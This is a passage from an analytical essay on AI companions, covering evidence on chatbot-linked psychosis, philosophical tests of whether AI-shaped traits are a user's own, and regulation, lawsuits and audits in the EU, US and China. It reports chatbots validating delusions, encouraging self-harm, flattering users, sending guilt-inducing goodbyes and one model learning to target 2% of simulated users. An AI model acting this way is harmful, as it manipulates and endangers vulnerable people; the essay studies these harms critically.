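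In other cases, it is just as hard to separate the chatbot's role from other causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional while using a chatbot intensively, but she had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. She relapsed three months later after stopping her antipsychotic medication and restarting the stimulants, while still using chatbots heavily. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man whose mania came from drugs. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, which could do serious harm even if the chatbot played no part in starting the episode.

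*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a search of thousands of Danish patient records found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs or encouraged self-harm. The largest American search is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026). Among 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, it identified 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. The researchers then judged what role the chatbot had played in each case.

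| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Developed a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI for ordinary things such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise if doctors ask new patients more questions and write more down. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so very few had been free of psychiatric problems.

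The researchers based these categories on doctors' notes and had no validated method for assigning them. The notes also miss anyone whose doctor never asked about chatbots. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show more precisely whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first.

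OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, figures that Bergson and colleagues quote. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.07% of them would be 350,000 people. Bergson and colleagues say that their own figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of weekly users and of messages.

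Finding signs of psychosis or mania in 350,000 users a week wouldn't prove that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Suppose 0.5% of adults have an illness that can cause these symptoms, and one in seven of them reveals it in a chat in a given week. OpenAI would then find signs in about 0.07% of users even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

To tell whether chatbots contribute to psychosis, researchers need to know the base rate, or how often similar people become ill without using chatbots much. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 such people have a first psychotic episode in a year, compared with 45 in every 100,000 heavy users with the same age, psychiatric history and drug use. Chatbots might then account for the extra 15 cases. Without a comparison group, all 45 cases could be attributed to AI, including the 30 that would have occurred anyway.

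The researchers would also have to record chatbot use before the first symptoms appeared. Mania can make people sleepless and talkative, so someone may write thousands of messages because an episode has already begun. Nobody has yet published such a comparison. The evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions is fairly strong, because the logs show them endorsing false beliefs as those beliefs grow. But only a handful of cases suggest that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, and those cases have other possible explanations.

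### Can looking after an AI be a purpose?

Some people devote themselves to an AI without being delusional about anything else. De Freitas has proposed that AI companions appeal to people's urge to care for others, and that urge can give structure to a person's day. According to PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, some Replika users felt the chatbot had helped them find existential meaning. In the logs Moore and colleagues collected, people devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and worried that its makers would erase it.

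In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), people who believed that an AI could think and plan were more likely to see it as a companion that could help them grow, and this link was stronger among those who found more meaning in life. That doesn't support the idea that such bonds appeal most to people whose lives lack meaning. The study covered only how people viewed AI companions. Whether caring for one gives people a purpose still needs testing.

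People who disagree about whether caring for an AI companion is worthwhile often disagree about what makes any purpose worthwhile. Sahandi and Banks describe bonds with AI as "valid subjective experiences". On that view, a retired nurse who gets up each morning to check on her AI companion has a sense of purpose as psychologists define it, because she has an aim she finds worth pursuing.

A critic would answer that care is supposed to do the other party some good. If the companion can't feel anything, the nurse resembles someone who spends years sending money to a pen friend who doesn't exist. The comparison fails if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, which is still unsettled. It also fails if she knows exactly what the companion is and enjoys the routine as someone else might enjoy restoring a steam engine, although the companion, unlike an engine, tells her that it gets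 lonely when she goes out.

*Living with AI Companions* points out that when someone redirects attention to an AI, their family and friends lose company and support. The nurse's routine harms nobody if she looks after her AI companion in the evening and still visits her sister on Sundays. But if she stops visiting because the companion says it misses her, her sister loses her company, and the nurse loses someone who could have looked after her in return.

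## If other people always shape who we are, what is wrong with AI doing so?

The retired nurse who looks after an AI companion gets her sense of purpose from a machine. This may alarm her sister, whose own aims also came from outside influences, perhaps their mother, a teacher or a novel she read at fifteen. Parents teach children what to be proud and ashamed of before the children can object. Friends change one another's tastes, and advertisers teach people to want things. If such influence is an ordinary part of life, AI can't be harming people merely by influencing their identity.

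Philosophers who value autonomy largely accept that other people always shape who we are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that everything people do is a response to circumstances they don't control. The difficulty is explaining why some influences, such as brainwashing, stop people from governing themselves and others don't. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, nobody would be autonomous if that meant creating one's values from nothing. To be autonomous, people need only be able to assess their values critically.

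The objection is even stronger if people have no fixed self to lose. A man's friends at 20, marriage at 30 and illness at 50 may each change what he wants, and it is hard to say which version of him is the real one. If none is, a chatbot that changes him again doesn't take away anything he was entitled to keep.

### A self made of relationships

On a relational view of the self, people become who they are through their interactions with parents, friends, teachers and colleagues. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self* (2025), describe the self as a continuing process in which preferences arise from these interactions instead of existing beforehand. They accept that people are individuals and think relationships explain how they become so.

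Schiller and colleagues treat this as a reason for concern, even though it seems to support the objection. If relationships make people who they are, it matters a great deal which relationships they have, just as diet matters because bodies are made from food. The researchers also don't assume that new technology is bad for people. They recall Plato's story in which a god offers the Egyptians writing as an aid to memory and a king warns that people will come to depend on it. Hardly anyone now sees writing as a threat to what it means to be human.

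They worry that generative AI "intercepts" people, meaning that it anticipates what people would do and acts first. When a chatbot drafts someone's poem, it makes many of the small, sometimes unconscious choices that would have made the poem recognisably theirs. An assistant that reads someone's calendar and messages may choose their restaurants. Because people often come to like what they are used to doing, its choices can become their tastes. An AI companion that learns what captivates its user may produce desires that the user's other relationships would never have prompted.

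Schiller and colleagues foresee two opposite results. A system could keep serving people's existing preferences, which would make it harder for them to notice that they want something different (the "essentialist self 2.0"). Or it could exploit the fact that preferences change, and keep finding new ones that hold people's attention. Schiller and colleagues suggest that a mixture might be the most profitable. But if both stability and constant change count as signs of interception, almost any result would fit their account, so researchers would have to say in advance which one they expected from a particular product.

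They also argue that increasingly accurate predictions could reduce people's sense that the future is open. Prediction alone doesn't seem to do this. A woman who knows what her husband will order doesn't limit his choice unless she orders for him before he sees the menu.

### When is a change one's own?

Suppose a woman called Ruth has always kept quiet at work. After six months with an AI companion, she speaks up in meetings, disagrees with her sister and thinks of herself as a confident person. She doesn't know that the company that runs the AI tested several styles of reply and chose praise for small acts of courage because it kept users talking longest. Is the confidence really hers?

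In the 1970s, the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that people act autonomously when they approve of the desires that move them. An unwilling addict wants a drug but wishes he didn't act on the desire, while a willing addict is content with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that the origin of the desire makes no difference on Frankfurt's account. Dworkin emphasised people's ability to ask whether they identify with a desire or would rather override it. On this view, Ruth's confidence is her own because she wants to speak up and is glad she does.

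The philosopher John Christman thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's original conditions. A desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

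Christman later reformulated the test in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, asking whether people would feel deeply alienated from a trait if they considered how they had acquired it. Being alienated from a trait means feeling constrained by it and wanting to reject it. A revolutionary might disown her devotion to the cause on discovering that it came only from being kidnapped and tortured. But someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out.

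The revision could change the verdict on Ruth. She could fail the original test, because she might well have resisted the praise if she had learned about the company's methods in the second week. Looking back now, she may be annoyed with the company but still happy to be confident, and if so she passes the revised test.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation threatens autonomy because it is hidden. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't weigh it along with everything else, so she acts partly for another person's reasons while believing they are her own. Susser and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions, but the idea extends naturally to traits. The table applies the three tests to four versions of Ruth's story, using Christman's later test for the middle column.

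| Ruth's situation | She approves of the change | She would not disown the change if she knew how it came about | Nobody hid the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company explains its methods, and she is glad of the change | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| The company hides its methods, but she would still be glad if she found out | Hers | Hers | Not hers |
| The company hides its methods, and she would disown her confidence if she found out | Hers, until she finds out | Not hers | Not hers |
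| The company explains its methods, but she now finds herself pushy and wishes she could stop | Not hers | Not hers | Hers |

The second row is the hardest to judge. There is good reason to blame the company for hiding its methods, but that is a poor reason to tell Ruth that her confidence belongs to someone else. The company can have wronged her by how it influenced her, even if she has made that confidence her own.

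The companion may even have made her more autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes theories in which people need to trust their own judgment to act on their values, and recognition from others helps them do so. It also gives the example of a brash teenager who has unwarranted confidence in his decisions. *AI-Mediated Self* makes a similar distinction between helping people feel capable and helping them judge their abilities accurately.

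None of the three tests shows whether Ruth's confidence is justified. If the companion praised everything she told it, she would be just as confident in poor ideas as in good ones. Some philosophers therefore add that autonomous people must be able to respond to reasons. On their view, if Ruth became less sure of herself when a colleague showed that she was wrong, that would be evidence that she is autonomous.

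### Could a manipulator produce the approval too?

If a hypnotist can make someone want something, he can presumably also make them approve of wanting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a standard objection to Frankfurt's account. Asking whether the person approves of their own approval doesn't help, because the hypnotist could have produced that too, and the checking would never end.

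Frankfurt argues that the endless checking stops when people commit themselves wholeheartedly and see no reason to deliberate further. But a successful cult produces the same state of mind. Frankfurt's early work gives his critics some support. In a 1971 passage quoted by Pomona College, he says that people can feel unfree when they realise that the match between their will and their wishes is "only a happy chance".

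Christman tries to rule out cases like the hypnotist by requiring that nothing distorts a person's reflection in a way that guarantees its result. His examples of such distortion are drugs, intimidation and an education so narrow that people can hardly raise questions. This requirement deals well with extreme cases, but its implications for Ruth are less clear. Suppose she wonders whether she likes the person she is becoming and asks her companion, which tells her that she has never been more herself. This reply is nothing like torture, and Christman accepts that everyone's reflection has some distortions.

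Ruth could check whether she still wants to be this person by going without the companion for a month, finding out how the company chose its replies and talking it over with her sister. Researchers could run a similar check on more people at the end of a companion trial. They could explain the training methods to a random half of the users, then ask everyone how far they identify with the ways they have changed. If the informed users disowned more of the changes, the training they hadn't known about would matter by their own standards.

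No such check would expose manipulation so thorough that nothing could end the victim's approval. The same is true of human influence, since a child raised in a closed sect may defend it for life.

### How different is AI's influence from other people's?

The company profits from Ruth's attention, but salespeople and public relations firms profit from attention too. Schiller and colleagues accept the comparison with public relations, but reply that AI can adapt to each person without waiting for employees to study an audience and write every message.

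A life coach is a closer parallel, because a coach who charges by the hour also has a reason to flatter clients into coming back. Few people would deny that confidence gained from a coach is the client's own. However, clients know they are paying by the hour and can discount the praise. Ruth may think her subscription is all the company wants from her, and not realise that the company also selects replies that keep her talking longer. The company's commercial interest does the most damage when it conflicts with her own interests and is hidden from her.

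People can be constantly available too. Parents are with small children for most of the day and influence them more deeply than any chatbot has yet influenced an adult. But parents get tired and lose their tempers, and children soon discover that other families do things differently. If relationships form the self, having several different ones lets people compare them. A companion that is always available becomes a problem when it displaces the others. Ruth's companion seems to have had the opposite effect, since she now talks more to her colleagues.

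A third difference is that the companion has no life of its own to protect. A human assistant may also spend the day anticipating what an employer wants, but Schiller and colleagues point out that the assistant still sees the world from a separate position. They argue that people understand themselves partly by being seen from outside, and that shame contributes to this. An AI that responds from within the user's perspective can't provide that outside view.

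There are good replies to this argument. Shame can be crippling, as Schiller and colleagues acknowledge, and many users value companions because they don't judge. People have long used diaries to work out who they are, even though a diary has no perspective either. People with a stake in someone's life can also give distorted advice, as when a mother who dreads an empty house talks her daughter out of a job abroad. The risk for Ruth is narrower. She practised disagreeing with something she couldn't offend, so she won't know how robust her confidence is until a colleague takes offence.

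Finally, one model can shape millions of people in the same way. So can a bestselling novel, a church or a national curriculum, and nobody expects everyone they reach to turn out alike. But a novel has the same words for everyone, so readers can compare their reactions and critics can attack it in public. Ruth's conversations are private, so she and other users may never learn that their companions praised them for the same things. A state school also answers to parents and voters in a way that a companion company doesn't.

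Schiller and colleagues add that generative AI's output tends towards an average that rarely reflects the person using it. The evidence that chatbots make people's self-concepts more alike is still weak, but if they did, the tests for autonomy wouldn't detect it. A million users could each approve of their new confidence, know how they came by it and have no complaint against the company, yet have become more alike in character. That would be a loss to society even if none of them had been wronged.

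Each of these features is familiar from human life, but they rarely occur together. A coach has a commercial interest but only a few dozen clients, a novel reaches millions but can't adapt to its reader, and a husband is nearly always there but has needs of his own. An AI companion can serve a commercial interest, be constantly available, reach millions of people and have no needs of its own. That combination is a better reason to treat it differently than any one of the features alone.

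### Which self deserves protection?

Suppose Ruth's sister wants to stop her from using the companion because, she says, the quiet Ruth was the real one. But Ruth may have been quiet because their father told his daughters not to show off. Protecting the earlier Ruth would then mean favoring the father's influence because it came first. Christman argues that no single "true self" can serve as the standard, since different parts of a person matter in different settings.

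Asking Ruth to reflect may not show whether her new confidence is her own either. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, which Christman discusses, Jude is plainly in love with his cousin Sue. But he is married to someone else and had a strict Christian upbringing, so when he examines his feelings he mistakes them for friendly concern. Similarly, if Ruth reflects and finds her confidence vulgar, she may be repeating her father's opinion. Tests that rely on her reflection would then count the confidence as alien, although it might express what she has always wanted.

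Some philosophers think certain ways of living are incompatible with autonomy, even if people sincerely endorse them. Their usual example is a woman who has come to believe that her husband has authority over her. They could say the same of a man who happily lets an AI companion make all his decisions. Opponents reply that, on this view, only people whose lives the theorist approves of would be autonomous.

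According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, overruling adults for their own good shows them less respect than letting them make their own mistakes, even when overruling them is justified. This argument is much weaker for young children, who don't yet have an adult's capacity to decide for themselves. It also doesn't count against telling Ruth how the company chose its replies, because that leaves the decision to her and helps her make it.

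Taking AI away from someone can reduce their autonomy. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) cites the philosopher Joel Anderson's idea that people need "scaffolding", which can include technology as well as other people, to live autonomously. If a man can face a job interview only after rehearsing it with a chatbot, taking the chatbot away to make him more independent would leave him less able to live as he chooses.

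## What protects users, and does it work?

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional manipulation by chatbots. Since July 2026 it has banned companion apps from excessively flattering users, encouraging dependence or obstructing users who want to leave. The European Union bans manipulative AI only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, while California and New York mainly require reminders and plans for helping suicidal users. Researchers have tested few of these protections directly, but experiments on flattery, attachment and screen time give some idea of which are likely to work.

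### What do the laws require?

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the ban on manipulation, which covers anyone who markets or uses an AI system that relies on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

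If the lonely man's chatbot invents a statistic about couples like his and he leaves his partner, a regulator would have to show that the false figure impaired his judgment, that he would otherwise have stayed, and that leaving was likely to harm him significantly. Process harm alone isn't enough. Another part of Article 5 bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it has the same harm threshold and doesn't mention loneliness. The European Commission has issued guidelines on what counts as significant harm, but they aren't binding, so courts will ultimately decide.

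The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that this ban took effect on the same date. A call centre, for example, may not use software to judge from its workers' voices whether they are bored. But the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) points out that the Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, such as faces and voices. They therefore don't apply to a chatbot that infers loneliness from typed messages. The ban also doesn't cover a companion app that analyses a user's voice at home.

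A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known European penalty against a companion app, however, was for breaking privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age checks.

In the United States, the main rules are state laws. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it probably includes some general assistants as well as companion apps. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When operators know a user is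 a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

California's SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for damages and requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*. SB 243 doesn't appear to have led to any widely reported case.

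California has already decided to replace the rules for minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a second statute, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators will have to establish every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they allow children on their platforms, they must assess the risk of severe psychological harm before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default.

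New York's law is simpler and has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Under the New York Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements*, anyone offering an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The Rockland County Business Journal reports that companions must tell users they are talking to AI at the start of each session and again every three hours. These reminders are for adults as well as children. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

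China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, regulate services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains them article by article. The Measures don't cover customer service, work assistants or education. Providers may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests, or design a service to replace real social contact or control users' psychology. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly without prolonging the conversation.

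The Measures also require a reminder for every two consecutive hours of use, and ban virtual partners and virtual family members for anyone under 18. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger people's lives or health and have harmful consequences. Regulators can also suspend a service.

Most of the visible effect came from companies changing their products before the deadline. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that three large chatbot platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, shut down the features that let users talk with custom characters. A smaller app, MoMood, had suspended its service in May, and local regulators had pressed another, EchoMe, to leave the app stores. An analyst told the newspaper that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 non-compliant AI characters. But when reporters tested another companion app after 15 July, they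 found that it had added identity checks but kept many of the same sexualised characters.

### Would the laws catch the influences that worry people?

The table applies these laws to three kinds of influence on an adult user.

| Law | A guilt-inducing goodbye | A flattering answer | A slow change in self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unlikely, since a few more minutes of chat rarely cause significant harm | Only if it is purposefully manipulative or deceptive and likely to lead to a seriously harmful decision | Very unlikely, since the ban depends on a particular decision |
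| California and New York | No | No, though the protocols apply if the user mentions suicide or self-harm | No |
| China's Measures | Yes, under the rule on leaving | Yes, if it caters to the user "excessively" | Only if it involves dependence, damaged relationships or a harmful decision |

China's rule on leaving a chat is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can say goodbye to an AI companion and read the reply, as researchers did in the audit of farewell messages. The rule applies whether the company wrote a guilt-inducing reply or the model learned it in training.

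Flattery is harder to regulate. The law scholar Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily that the Measures give no measurable threshold for encouraging addiction or for when a user's emotions require human intervention. The word "excessively" is also hard to measure. A chatbot that tells the man he was right to be hurt may be comforting or flattering him, and the inspector would need to know what happened in the quarrel to tell which.

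A slow change in self-image is the hardest harm to detect, because laws usually apply only after a specific event, such as a decision, an injury or a complaint. A user who gradually comes to believe that no human could love him may never complain, because he thinks he has learned the truth about himself. A regulator could find such changes only by requiring companies to measure users' self-concept over months and compare the results with those of similar people who don't use the product.

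The Chinese rules on dependence have the side effect of making companies read users' emotions, since they must do so to notice that someone is distressed or dependent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that an earlier draft told providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy. The final version still requires providers to respond to signs of distress and dependence. Current models are poor at recognising what an individual user feels, so they will miss some people in trouble and interrupt others who are fine. A company that improves its readings to comply could also use them to keep people talking.

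### What have the lawsuits achieved?

Families have gone to court over harm that regulators didn't prevent. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had talked intensively with one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

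The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) listed OpenAI among the companies still facing such suits that December.

These cases are about deaths and alleged product defects, so even a verdict for the families wouldn't establish that chatbots change people's identity. The cases have still affected the companies. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and in October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

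Character.AI has since created a different risk for its users by putting its platform and their private chats up for sale. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), published on 24 November, reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan, which included an auction on 1 December. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and the sale had no safeguards for the people who wrote them.

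A user might have told an AI character about an affair, an illness or a wish to die. A company that bought records of these chats could use them to train a more persuasive chatbot or to choose which users to approach with an offer. The rules on reminders and suicide protocols don't prevent this. China's Measures offer more protection because they generally require a user's explicit consent before a provider shares chats with a third party, and they give users the right to delete their chats.

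### Do reminders and breaks help?

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human would help people who had been deceived, but most companion users already know this. The Bennett School of Public Policy quotes a Reddit user who wrote of an AI companion, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". Participants in the British trials of relationship-seeking chatbots also knew they were talking to AI, and many still grew sadder about losing it.

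Knowing that advice comes from a machine doesn't seem to weaken its influence much either. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a flattering reply as human or AI made no detectable difference to its influence. Even an explicit warning about flattery didn't reliably help, and it could do harm if it made people wrongly feel protected.

Low trust doesn't stop people from using AI companions for emotional support. Muldoon and Mullally surveyed 1,160 British adults aged 18 to 24. Only one in four said they trusted their AI companion "completely" or "quite a bit", but two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Someone can doubt a chatbot's judgment and still find it comforting to talk to.

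A reminder that nobody is there could also take away some of the comfort when a distressed person most needs it, because much of the relief that companions provide comes from feeling heard. Researchers could test this by randomly varying when reminders appear and measuring distress and later use.

A simpler flaw of break reminders is that they depend on continuous use. The lonely man talks to his chatbot for about an hour most evenings. If he does this six days a week, he will spend over 300 hours a year on it without ever reaching the two hours that trigger a reminder in China, or the three hours in New York and California. Counting hours per week rather than per session would identify far more heavy users.

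A pop-up is also easy to dismiss. The best evidence that limits can work comes from the experiment in which people cut their phone use by setting themselves limits that were hard to override. The result may not apply to AI companions, since many users don't want to cut down. But it suggests that an app could help those who do by letting them set a weekly limit that takes a day to undo.

### Can age limits work?

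Until recently, many age limits relied on a question that a child could answer falsely. When Southern Metropolis Daily tested several Chinese companion apps in April and May 2026, reporters could skip the "youth mode" with one tap. Under California's proposed rules for chatbots opened in a web browser, a user's own statement of age would no longer be enough. As alternatives, Eichen and Leong list estimating age from a face, checking an identity document, and using cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. For apps, a phone's operating system will send them the age bracket recorded when the owner set up the account.

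Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes on a large platform. Suppose a company used software to estimate the ages of Character.AI's 21 million American account holders from their faces, and the software was wrong about 5% of minors and 5% of adults. If the registered ages were correct, 2.1 million of the account holders would be minors, and the software would let through 105,000 minors and block 945,000 adults. Those adults would have to show identification or accept a chatbot designed for minors. Stricter software would block more minors but also more adults.

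No trial has yet shown that keeping teenagers off companion apps improves their mental health or protects their sense of who they are. Most experiments on AI companions recruited adults. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. The survey can't show whether AI made them feel that way or attracted children who already did.

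The stronger argument for protecting children first is that they are less able to recognise manipulation and have more of their identity still to form. This justifies caution before the evidence is in, but it doesn't settle whether a complete ban is better than a safer product. The Bennett School of Public Policy notes that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he believed the state couldn't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

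### Do safer defaults and tests work?

The evidence is better for changing how a chatbot behaves than for warning users about it. In the British trials, distant chatbots were about as helpful as relationship-seeking ones, and fewer of their users fitted the "dependency" profile. At the rate estimated in those trials, about 43,000 fewer people would fit that profile if a million users had a distant chatbot instead of a relationship-seeking one.

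The same trials give reasons not to expect too much from distant chatbots. People who used them were no healthier after a month and liked them less, so some might switch to a warmer competitor. Talking about personal matters also raised reliance more than the chatbot's manner did, and a company can hardly stop the man from mentioning his relationship.

Results for memory are even less encouraging. Adam's Law requires operators to turn off long-term memory by default for children, but in the one large trial that tested it, memory had no detectable effect on how much British adults liked the chatbot or on their health. The trial therefore doesn't support turning memory off as a protection against attachment. Turning it off still protects privacy, because a company can't sell or leak data it hasn't kept.

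Developers' own tests have led to some improvements, such as Anthropic's reduction of sycophancy in relationship advice. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released a GPT-4o update that proved overly flattering. But a model can pass the usual tests and still exploit a small group of people, as one did when it learned to target 2% of simulated users.

An independent auditor could make the tests harder to pass by using the same product as the public, since public chatbots can be more sycophantic than the versions developers get. The conversations should be long, because models endorsed delusions more often after hundreds of messages, and some should involve simulated users who are distressed or dependent. The company could also ask a random sample of real users a month later whether the chatbot's advice had helped them. Adam's Law will require independent audits of chatbots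 that children use, but their value will depend on whether auditors test more than short conversations with users who are happy and well-adjusted.

### The case against tight rules

The Chinese closures show that tight rules can distress users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. Other users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to different apps. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed people to another of its apps for AI characters, so some of the demand moved there.

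The Measures didn't order ByteDance to close the feature. Zhang Linghan thinks platforms shut down all user-made characters because they feared that some of the many characters would become emotional companions without anyone noticing. The maximum fine of about $30,000 can hardly have worried companies of that size, but suspension of the whole service would have been a much bigger threat. When rules are vague, companies can't tell in advance which products break the law, so they may remove harmless ones along with harmful ones.

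Isolated people have the most to lose if chatbots become unavailable. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the news agency that AI had supported her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. In Britain, 16,522 people have been waiting more than 18 months for mental health treatment, according to figures the Bennett School of Public Policy cites. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. But the trials have found little evidence that general-purpose companions improve health, so the strongest case is for keeping purpose-built tools such as Therabot available.

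Protection can also reduce privacy. An adult who has to show a passport before discussing a sexual problem or an abusive husband may not ask. China's rules let parents see summaries of how their children use a companion, and Adam's Law allows an operator to notify a linked parent about an imminent risk of suicide. Either could save a child's life. But a teenager who is afraid of their parents may stop confiding in the chatbot and may have nobody else to tell.

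Rules about emotional influence also give governments power over people's private lives. The article of China's rules that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that promotes "historical nihilism" or violates socialist core values, so the same inspectors enforce both bans. ABC News found that Chinese users commonly suspect the government wants women to give up virtual partners and have children, and Song repeated this suspicion.

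Adults may reasonably choose an AI companion that others think is bad for them, just as they may stay in a dull marriage. Respecting that choice doesn't require letting companies manipulate them. A rule that companions must let people leave doesn't restrict users who want to keep talking. A ban on virtual partners for adults, however, would take away the relationship itself, and a ban on excessive flattery would require someone else to decide how much praise is good for the user.
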